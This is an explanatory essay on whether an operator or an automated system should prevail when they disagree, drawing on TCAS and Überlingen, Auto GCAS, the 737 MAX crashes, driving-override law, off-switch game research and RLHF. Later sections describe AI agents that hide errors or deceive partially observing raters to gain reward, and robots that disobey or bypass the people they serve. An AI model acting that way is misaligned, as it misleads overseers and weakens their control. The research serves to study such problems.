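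The benchmark is less helpful for deciding how a car should move. A careful driver edges out at the junction to get a view that the robotaxi already has, so it makes little sense to require the robotaxi to edge out merely because a person would have to. Regulators would need a different reason, such as evidence that cyclists brake or swerve less often when a robotaxi edges out than when it turns at once.

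## Who prevails when operator and machine disagree: lessons from aircraft and cars

A passenger alarmed by the robotaxi's turn at the junction can do little about it, but pilots, safety drivers and owners of partly automated cars can override the system. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance whose judgement should prevail. Airlines have faced this question since the 1990s, when they began fitting a collision-avoidance system whose advice can contradict an air traffic controller's instructions.

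The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft to measure their distance and read their altitude. If another aircraft may come too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory to prepare the crew. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, such as a voice calling "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend, which is safe only if neither crew does the opposite.

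### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet (11,000 m) towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal air accident investigation agency.

A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. A second controller had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, so the first was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies. A delayed Airbus was taking up most of the controller's attention. Maintenance work had disabled the conflict warnings on the radar screen. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

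| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| **50** | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| **43** | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. |
| **36** | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew has just begun to descend. The Boeing's captain follows the advisory. |
| **33** | A copilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says "climb". The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
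| **30** | The pilot flying the Tupolev pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| **29** | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the pilot soon pushes the nose down again. |
| **22** | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster. |
| **13** | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller is dealing with the Airbus and does not notice. |
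| **8** | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot repeats that it says "climb". |
| **0** | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard. |

The copilot who twice questioned the descent had no official duties on that flight. The controller also made the crew's decision harder by telling them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either source of advice would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. At impact, both aircraft were about 1,100 feet below their original altitude. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well beneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed, or even stayed level, the Boeing would have passed beneath it.

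The controller had less information than TCAS about what the Boeing was doing. The Zurich radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent 8 seconds before the collision. The controller could learn that TCAS had advised the Boeing to descend only if its crew reported this by radio. The two TCAS units had coordinated which aircraft would climb and which would descend. They sent the Boeing down because it was slightly lower, by 50 feet at most, so the flight paths would not cross.

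TCAS can reverse its advice if a crew goes the wrong way, but the version on these aircraft did so only under strict conditions, including that the aircraft be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its advice. A later version, which Europe now requires, can also do so in this situation.

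### What the rules said

At the time, the rules were unclear about whether the crew should follow the advisory or air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory, but another passage described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. BFU called the regulations incomplete and partially contradictory, and listed this as one cause of the accident.

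The danger was known before Überlingen. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), a safety bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, was in preparation when the accident happened. It described a case in which a controller's instruction had contradicted an advisory.

Three months after the crash, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller says, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. For example, a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority over TCAS. ICAO changed its procedures in late 2003. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office FOCA, states that pilots must now respond immediately, even if this contradicts air traffic control.

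One reason for a firm rule is that each crew needs to be able to count on the other's response, because a pilot who improvises makes the advice in the other cockpit wrong as well. One objection is that the rule takes away the pilot's judgement when it may be most needed. BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but argued that they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS does, and that checking with a controller could use up the time left to act.

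### How often pilots follow the advice

Pilots still often respond incorrectly to TCAS resolution advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, using 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. It assessed responses by two methods. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with fixed thresholds, and Method B also allows for the pilot's reaction time and how quickly an aircraft can change direction. The figures for opposite responses come from SKYbrary's summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

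| Pilots' responses | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed correctly after 8 seconds** | 38% | 55% |
| **Followed correctly after 12 seconds** | 55% | 54% |
| **Went the opposite way after 8 seconds** | 34% | 1% |
| **Went the opposite way after 12 seconds** | 17% | 1% |

The 34% figure is almost certainly too high. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when its crew gets an advisory to descend. Pilots have 5 seconds to react, and the standard manoeuvre then slows the climb by about 480 feet per minute each second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 550 feet per minute, even though the pilot has done everything right. Method A can wrongly count this as disobedience. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends Method B.

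Under Method B, a further 31% of pilots were moving in the right direction after 8 seconds, but too weakly. Pilots therefore rarely defy an advisory outright, but they often respond slowly or half-heartedly. They did worse with advisories to climb or descend, the kind issued at Überlingen. They followed no more than a third of these correctly by either method, and about 5% went the opposite way under Method B.

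Radar data cannot show why pilots respond as they do, but an earlier survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries gives some indication. According to *TCAS RA not followed*, a summary by EUROCONTROL and IATA, pilots had not followed 15% of advisories, most often (in 45% of cases) because they could see the other aircraft. However, it can be hard to judge another aircraft's height by eye, and the pilot may be looking at the wrong one. The pilot also cannot see what advice the other crew has received.

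Regular simulator training with realistic, unannounced scenarios can help, and so can giving the pilot less to do. Airbus has developed a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides a pilot's manual flying. When the autopilot is on, it can carry out the advisory while the crew monitors.

### A system that waits for the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes full control of the aircraft, but only at the last moment. It has been in service on F-16 fighters since 2014. The software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at about five times the normal force of gravity (5 g).

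Its designers gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose. A system that pulled up during an attack run or a low-level exercise could put the pilot in danger, and pilots would soon switch it off.

Auto GCAS waits until after the point when a pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have pulled up. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by then is most likely unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. This removes most disagreements, because the system rarely acts while the pilot has a different plan. Pilots can still override it if it acts wrongly.

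Intervening late leaves a smaller margin for error. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees at 200 m/s, about 390 knots. It loses 100 m of height every second until it starts to pull up. A 5 g pull gives it a turning radius of roughly 1,000 m, so it loses about 134 m more while levelling out. A pilot who starts to pull up two seconds before the last possible moment has 200 m to spare. A system that waits until half a second before that moment has only 50 m, so an error of 60 m in the terrain map or the aircraft's position would be fatal.

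In 2016, a trainee F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The jet dived at more than 600 knots while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted to recover, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots and nearly as many aircraft. The evidence that the system made the difference is strong when the pilot was unconscious, because that pilot could not have been about to pull up.

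TCAS cannot wait this long, because airliners manoeuvre gently and their crews need about half a minute to build up a safe vertical distance. That early, pilots and controllers may still have their own plans. Cars fall in between. Automatic emergency braking also acts late, to avoid interrupting drivers who are about to brake themselves, but an automated car that always waited would lose the benefit of early, gentle braking.

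### What safety drivers' interventions can show

When a safety driver takes over from a test car, the driver may have prevented a crash, interrupted a sound manoeuvre or caused a new danger, as when a Waymo driver steered into a motorcyclist in 2018. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at RAND class disengagements as a "leading" measure of safety, which developers can use before there have been enough crashes to calculate reliable rates. But an override also prevents developers from seeing what the car would have done, which would be the most useful evidence.

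Developers therefore simulate what would have happened without the driver's intervention, by replaying the recorded scene and letting the software continue. Without this step, a company with vigilant safety drivers could report very few crashes however bad its software was. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with safety drivers in Arizona. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and in simulation they had another 29 that the drivers had prevented by taking over. A list of real collisions would have left out more than 60% of the total.

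The result depends on how the simulated road users behave. In the recording, the real ones were responding to the safety driver's manoeuvre. If the simulator repeats their movements exactly, a driver who would have braked for the car may run into it instead, and the simulation shows too many crashes. If the simulated road users react quickly and perfectly, it shows too few. The company usually chooses the model of their behaviour, and it has an interest in the result.

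A perception gap can introduce a more serious bias. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. If engineers reconstruct the scene only from what the software detected, the simulation repeats the original error and leaves the pedestrian out. The simulated car drives on without hitting anyone, so the override looks unnecessary. To avoid this, someone who did not rely on the software's output has to check the raw video and add whatever is missing.

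Such errors could also affect future driving, because safety drivers may wait longer before overriding the system if their company tells them that most of their overrides were needless. Waiting longer is good if the simulations are right, but dangerous if the drivers had been seeing things that the system missed.

### Legal limits on a driver's override

Regulation 157, the UNECE's lane-keeping rules, generally lets the driver prevail. Steering overrides the system if the force and duration exceed a reasonable threshold, meant to exclude accidental nudges. Braking harder than the system also overrides it.

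The one exception is that the system may reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input if it has detected an imminent risk of collision due to that input. For example, if a driver starts to swerve around debris and the sensors detect a motorcycle alongside, the car may resist the steering. The system may not override the driver merely because its planned manoeuvre is better. The exception is also optional, so a manufacturer can design the car to always follow the driver's steering.

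The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered a related problem in their review of British law. Respondents to their consultation feared that the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car might take over unnecessarily or without enough thought. A drowsy passenger could knock the wheel, or someone could press the accelerator without looking at the road. The commissions recommended that Britain work through the UNECE to secure safeguards against "unwitting" takeovers, and include them in its own vehicle approval rules. For example, a car might check that the person's head and eyes are facing the road before it gives up control.

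These safeguards would do little when a driver deliberately makes the wrong manoeuvre. The Waymo safety driver in 2018 was looking at the road and intended to change lanes, so a check on attention would have allowed the manoeuvre. The UNECE exception could have let the car resist it, because the system was tracking the motorcycle.

### Automation surprise, misuse and disuse

Rules about overrides work only if operators understand what the system is doing. *Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes what happens when they don't. An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they expected, and they cannot tell why.

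In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The crew kept pushing the nose down to continue the approach, not fully realising that the autopilot was adjusting the tail to raise it. Neither input cancelled the other, and the aircraft eventually pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

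In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use the term "misuse" for relying too much on automation. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time. The safety driver, who was there to make up for such failures, had been looking at a phone.

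Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation, often because of false alarms. In 1987, a crew driving Conrail locomotives near Chase, Maryland, passed a stop signal and entered the path of an Amtrak passenger train. Someone had muted the cab's warning whistle with tape. The collision killed 16 people.

Disuse and misuse call for opposite remedies, so general advice to trust a system more, or to trust it less, is of little help. Telling pilots to follow TCAS more readily corrects disuse, but the same message would have worsened the Uber driver's over-reliance. Frequent unnecessary alarms encourage disuse. Long periods without any failure encourage misuse, so the operators of a very good system are likely to be poorly prepared for its rare mistakes.

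### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system overrode pilots who were right. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's new engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. When MCAS registered a high angle, it moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

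The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to stalling. The captain corrected this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds later. The crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. Pulling back on the column, which stopped other automatic nose-down movements of the tail, did not stop MCAS.

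Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and survived after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. Boeing published instructions after that crash, and the Ethiopian crew switched the motor off. But they were flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail for them to move it back by hand. They turned the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

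A rule drawn from Überlingen that pilots should always obey the machine would have been wrong in the Lion Air case. At Überlingen, TCAS had information that the Tupolev's crew lacked, because it had registered the Boeing's advisory to descend. If the crew had seen everything TCAS had, they would probably have climbed. MCAS had no such advantage over the Lion Air pilots. It relied on one sensor and ignored a second that contradicted it, while the pilots had other instruments showing that the aircraft was diving. Seeing the single reading behind MCAS's actions would have given them good reason to reject it.

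Obeying a false alarm was also much more dangerous with MCAS than with TCAS. In March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received TCAS advisories about aircraft that did not exist. Following such an advisory usually means a brief change of altitude or another attempt at landing, whereas following MCAS in response to a false alarm meant flying into the ground. Requiring pilots to obey immediately is therefore much easier to defend for TCAS, even though it can also be wrong.

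The MAX pilots also had no other crew depending on them to let the nose drop, so a firm rule in favour of the machine would not have improved coordination. At Überlingen, by contrast, the Boeing crew's correct response became dangerous because the other crew disobeyed its advisory.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never so strongly that the pilots cannot counter it with the control column. A car that suppresses a driver's steering needs similar protection. If a single faulty radar reading can make it detect a motorcycle that isn't there, it could repeatedly stop the driver from steering away from a real obstacle.

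## When a better-informed machine should defer to a person

Suppose the robotaxi at the junction has an operator who can veto the turn but cannot see past the parked car. The hidden lane is clear with probability 0.6. Going scores +1 if the lane is clear and −10 if it is blocked, and stopping scores 0. With no other information, going scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 on average, so the operator always stops the car.

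The robotaxi goes whenever the lane is clear. When the lane is blocked, it produces a false clear with probability *e* and goes anyway. Its average score is therefore

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 0.6 − 4e,

which beats the operator's veto only if *e* is below 0.15.

The operator who always vetoes is ignoring some evidence, because the system proposes going much more often when the lane is clear. After that proposal, the probability that the lane is clear is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4*e*). With these scores, going is worthwhile if that probability is above 10/11, or about 91%, which again requires *e* to be below 0.15.

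| False-clear rate *e* | Robotaxi's average score | Chance the lane is clear, given a proposal to go | Best choice for an operator who knows *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0.56 | 99% | Allow the turn |
| **0.10** | 0.20 | 94% | Allow the turn |
| **0.15** | 0 | 91% | Either |
| **0.30** | −0.60 | 83% | Veto the turn |

An operator who knows *e* and sees the proposal should therefore reach the same verdict as the calculation for the machine, even without seeing the lane. If the two sides agree about the scores but still reach different verdicts, they must disagree about *e*.

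Estimating *e* requires a record of blocked lanes, since a false clear can only happen when the lane is blocked. If the system has faced 19 blocked lanes without a false clear, a tester can be 95% confident that *e* is below 0.15. But a collision is far more than ten times as bad as a short wait. If it is 10,000 times as bad, *e* has to be below 0.00015, and the tester needs about 20,000 blocked lanes without a false clear. Someone also has to confirm that each lane was blocked without relying on the car's own log. An operator with two seconds to decide can do none of this, so they depend on whoever tested the system beforehand.

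### The off-switch game

Alignment researchers have studied the related question of why a machine would let a person stop it at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's purpose is to do what the person wants, but the robot is uncertain what that is. The person knows how much the action is worth to them, *U*. Switching off is worth 0.

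A rational person lets the robot proceed only when *U* is positive, so waiting gives the robot all the good outcomes without the bad ones. Suppose the robot's software estimates an 80% chance that the person values the action at +1 and a 20% chance that they value it at −2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average, while waiting is worth 0.8. In general, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever *U* could be either positive or negative.

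The benefit of deferring disappears if the software is certain what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about human preferences gives a machine a reason to accept correction, and that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. But in their calculations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

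People also make mistakes. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.2*p*, which beats acting immediately only if *p* is below one third. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

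The result does not transfer easily to the junction. In the original game, the person always knows what the action is worth, so switching the robot off is strong evidence that the action was bad. At the junction, the uncertainty is about the lane, not about whether the operator wants to avoid a crash. The robotaxi has better evidence about the lane than the operator, who can't see it, so the operator's veto is much weaker evidence that the action is bad.

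### When each side has information the other lacks

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. The machine and the person each get their own observations, and the machine then acts, waits or switches itself off as before. Both want the same outcome, and the person is perfectly rational.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some of the user's files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is "legacy" or "modern". All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

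| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code and the user learns nothing about the code, the user should block it on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A user with version 1.0 can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and block it.

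| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| **The assistant alone** | 0.5 |
| **The user alone** | 1 |
| **The assistant runs legacy code and asks about modern code** | 1.75 |
| **The assistant tells the user the code type, and the user decides** | 2 |

Garber and colleagues show that the plan scoring 1.75 is the best available when the assistant and the user cannot exchange messages. An assistant that shares the user's goals therefore has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational user half the time. It can avoid this if it can pass on everything it has observed, as in the last row, because the user can then make every decision with no loss.

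One side can also make every decision if it already has all the relevant information that the other has, even if it doesn't know everything about the situation. A robotaxi may not meet this condition, even though its sensors cover everything the passenger can see of the road. The Waymo that drove into an arrest in Los Angeles lacked information that any bystander had.

Garber and colleagues prove that a machine should sometimes defer less when the person learns more. In a variant with three operating systems, a user who sees only part of the version number does best if the assistant always asks, and the average score is 1. If the user can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average to 1.33. The assistant then asks only about the other type, so the user knows which type it is and can refuse it on the one computer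 where it would do serious damage. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can also make it ask less often.

These results show what can happen in carefully chosen examples, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their model covers a single decision, applies no penalty for asking, and assumes that both sides know how reliable each other's observations are. At the junction, this would mean that the operator already knows *e*, which is the main thing in dispute. The scores may also leave out something people care about, such as having a say in the decision.

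Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores what the machine's question reveals, a mistake similar to that of the operator who always vetoes. With such a person, extra information can make the average result worse, which never happens when both sides play optimally.

### Making a warning count

A person can also be too willing to proceed. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, with a machine that learns when to act and when to ask. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information for both the machine and the person. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its cameras and force sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the load will probably fall. The operator on the floor cannot see this and thinks there is a 30% chance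 of such a hazard.

A safe grasp is worth +430 to the operator and a hazardous one −840. The operator's evidence gives a 70% chance that the grasp is safe, so its expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The operator would therefore allow it even if the robot asked, as long as they regarded the question as routine. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot's software predicts that it would achieve nothing, so the robot doesn't ask and the load probably falls.

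If the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, and the operator knows this, the operator can infer the danger from the question and stops the grasp. Tong calculates an average gain of 96 per task, even allowing for a 50% chance that the operator is someone who would not want to stop. The operator could also learn about the hazard by seeing loads fall, but only after the damage had happened. This suggests that a car should ask for help rarely enough for each request to be informative, since a remote assistant who was asked about every parked car would learn little from each request.

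The robot in the model is in a worse position than a robotaxi because it cannot cancel its own grasp. A robotaxi that detects an unlit cyclist can brake without human approval.

### Refusing an order and taking control

Researchers call it "intelligent disobedience" when a guide dog refuses to lead a blind person into traffic. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) distinguishes a dog that refuses to cross the road from one that briefly takes control by pulling its handler away from an obstacle. The distinction is useful for cars because a wrong refusal usually wastes time, while wrongly taking control can cause a crash.

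Suppose the operator now has good reason to think the lane is clear, with a probability of 0.95, and orders the car to go. Using the earlier scores, always obeying this order gives an average score of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. The system may refuse, but its detector is poor: it misses half of all blocked lanes and wrongly refuses to enter a quarter of the clear ones. Allowing refusals still raises the average score slightly, to about 0.46. In every 100 turns, refusals prevent an average of 2.5 collisions and cause about 24 needless stops.

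By contrast, a system in the original example that can override the operator's veto, with a false-clear rate of 0.10, raises the average score from 0 to 0.20. But in every 100 turns, it also causes four collisions that the veto would have prevented. A system that can only refuse adds no such collisions, as long as the operator looks as carefully as before and the stop doesn't surprise the driver behind. So there is a good case for requiring stronger evidence before a machine may go against a person's wishes than before it may stop.

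*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) analyses this relationship mathematically. A person gives orders and can tell which ones lead straight to the goal, but cannot tell which of the others are harmful. The assistant can tell all of them apart, and either obeys or refuses each one. It gains a point for refusing a harmful order and loses one for refusing a harmless order or obeying a harmful one. Its best policy is to refuse only harmful orders. If a safe route to the goal exists, the pair will reach the goal when both play optimally.

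However, the assistant earns points for refusing harmful orders, so it benefits from situations in which the person can never reach the goal and keeps giving such orders. Hornig and Mirsky call these situations "safety traps". The person can avoid them by repeatedly giving orders that lead to the goal, because the assistant loses points for refusing those. Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the surroundings don't change and that the assistant never misjudges an order, though they acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes.

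### When confidence rests on a wrong model

A machine may reject an order because it is wrong about what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates the person's preferences from the orders and does whatever best fits that estimate, even if this means disobeying.

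If a robot has the right model of a person, acting on what it infers the person wants works at least as well on average as always obeying, and better when the person is prone to mistakes. To do better, the robot must sometimes disobey, since an always-obedient robot can do no better than its orders. Milli and colleagues therefore find a trade-off between obedience and how much good the robot can do.

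The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the robotaxi's software considers only travel time and the risk of a collision, while the operator also wants to avoid frightening the cyclist. The operator orders the car to edge forward. If no balance of time and risk would make edging forward the best choice, the software treats the order as a mistake and turns immediately. In the paper's simulations, robots whose models left out relevant considerations disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

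The software's model of the road can also be wrong. If it is 99% confident that a lane is clear, going appears to be worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. But if only 85% of the lanes it rates this way are clear, going is worth 0.85 − 1.50 = −0.65. Rechecking the same confidence score would not reveal the error. The software needs a check that does not share that error, as did the system behind the 737 MAX crashes, which relied on a single faulty sensor.

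Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect when a robot's model is missing considerations. The robot obeys a few initial orders (ten in their simulation) and records how often its own model would have led to the same action. If the actions rarely match, the model is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying. Robots with this check did better than robots without it when considerations were missing, and about as well when none were.

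A perception gap could make the check give the wrong result. An operator who cannot see that the lane is empty will also give orders that fit no sensible set of preferences, so the car might conclude that its own model is incomplete when only the operator's view is incomplete. It would then obey, which only causes a delay if the order is to stop, but is dangerous if the order is to change lanes into a motorcycle that the operator hasn't noticed. The paper's advice to err on the side of obedience for now is therefore safest for orders to stop or wait.

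### Raters who see less than the system

Perception gaps can also affect a machine's behaviour during training, before any operator uses it. Developers train many AI systems, including ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses or actions and choose the better one. Software learns to predict their choices, and training then steers the system towards behaviour people are likely to prefer.

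*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. In one example, an AI assistant tries to install software and fails, but can hide the error message. Raters who see only the log may prefer a run that shows no error, and training then rewards the assistant for hiding it. The paper calls this "deceptive inflation", because the system earns higher ratings by making its results seem better than they are, whether or not it intends to deceive.

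The opposite fault is "overjustification", in which the system sacrifices performance to correct an unfairly low impression. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves the log empty. If raters are too suspicious of an empty log, the assistant learns to produce a long, detailed one that they would rather not read. Raters can't solve the problem just by becoming more trusting or more suspicious. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour with the best ratings is not the best behaviour, it must involve at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

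Both faults could arise in a robotaxi trained on raters' judgements of videos filmed from the passenger seat. One car might brake early for a child whom only the lidar has detected, while another drives past smoothly and, by luck, hits no one. Raters would probably prefer the smooth ride, and the car would learn to take the risk. At the junction, raters would mark down a safe, immediate turn, and the car would learn to edge forward whether or not this made anyone safer.

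One remedy is to take the raters' limited view into account when interpreting their choices. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four simple cases. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, while this method led to the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method cannot always work, because some outcomes look identical to raters. If a rater can't distinguish a safe turn from a lucky one, their choices can't show how strongly they would object to the lucky one.

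*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea with the example of a robot hand that learned to hold itself in front of a ball because raters watching a video thought it was grasping the ball and scored it well. If developers knew what the raters believed, they could treat the good ratings as approval of a real grasp. The paper acknowledges that nobody can model such beliefs precisely.

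More recent experiments suggest that the problem can become severe. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (November 2026) tested AI agents on role-playing, shopping and question-answering tasks in which they could take actions that raters would not see. Training the agents for task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100% on all three tasks. A new training method, designed for evaluators who have only a partial view, reduced it to almost zero. On the shopping and question-answering tasks, agents trained this way also had the highest rate of success without using forbidden tools. None of the tasks involved driving, but the results show that developers do not always have to choose between honesty and performance.

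A more direct option for developers of automated cars is to show raters the lidar data. Raters could then see the child behind the parked car, if the lidar had detected the child. But the lidar data, like the passenger's screen, would not reveal a false clear. To catch one, raters would need footage from another source, such as a roadside camera, for at least a sample of cases.

### Copying drivers with different senses

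Instead of asking people for ratings, developers can train a car to imitate recorded human drivers. This can go wrong if the recordings omit something the drivers responded to. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives the example of motorway traffic filmed by drones, which cannot capture the cars' indicators.

A driver in the fast lane slows down whenever a car ahead in the slow lane signals that it is about to move over. The drone's recording doesn't show the signal, so the driver seems to slow down or accelerate for no reason. A system that copies these frequencies will slow down and accelerate at random. If the car ahead signals on 30% of occasions, the system will slow down 30% of the time, whether or not there is a signal. On 21% of occasions (70% of 30%), it will therefore keep going or accelerate while the other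 car is moving into its lane.

Software could learn another false lesson from the same recording. The indicator explains both why the car ahead moves over and why the driver behind slows down. But in the recording, the car ahead moves over only when the driver behind slows down, so software might conclude that accelerating would keep the car ahead in the slow lane.

Developers can sometimes recover the right rule if they know how the recording differs from what the driver saw. Suppose a better camera registers 80% of the signals and wrongly registers one on 10% of the occasions when the indicator is off. The driver slows with a signal on the recording on 24% of all occasions, and slows without one on 6%. If *x* is the true share of occasions on which the driver slows with the indicator on, and *y* the share with it off, then

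0.8x + 0.1y = 0.24 and 0.2x + 0.9y = 0.06.

The solution is x = 0.3 and y = 0, so the driver slows only when the indicator is on. A car that can detect indicators can then follow this rule. The original drone footage would give only one equation, x + y = 0.3, and many different rules would fit it. Etesami and Geiger give a method for finding all of them. They tested it on simulated driving and on real motorway recordings with artificial sensor errors added, so the tests did not show that the method makes a car on the road safer.

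At the junction, the car sees more than the driver it is copying. A car with a roof lidar may therefore learn to edge out beside parked cars as people do, without learning that they do it to get a better view. At a crossing, the driver may have better information than the car. A driver sensibly sets off when a pedestrian waves them on, but software that misses the wave may learn that it is sometimes fine to drive towards a waiting pedestrian.

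*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem with a software teacher. Developers often train a driving system in CARLA, a driving simulator, by having this "student" copy an expert program with access to the exact position of every vehicle. The expert reacts to vehicles hidden from the student's sensors, so the student sees it brake for no apparent reason. The researchers limited the expert's extra information and made its driving reflect what the student could detect. The resulting system achieved the best driving results in CARLA at the time. The researchers also gave the student clearer directions about its route, so the improvement did not come solely from closing the perception gap. Still, the results suggest that a teacher that drives well using information the student lacks may be less useful than one that shares the student's limits.

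### Giving control to whoever senses better

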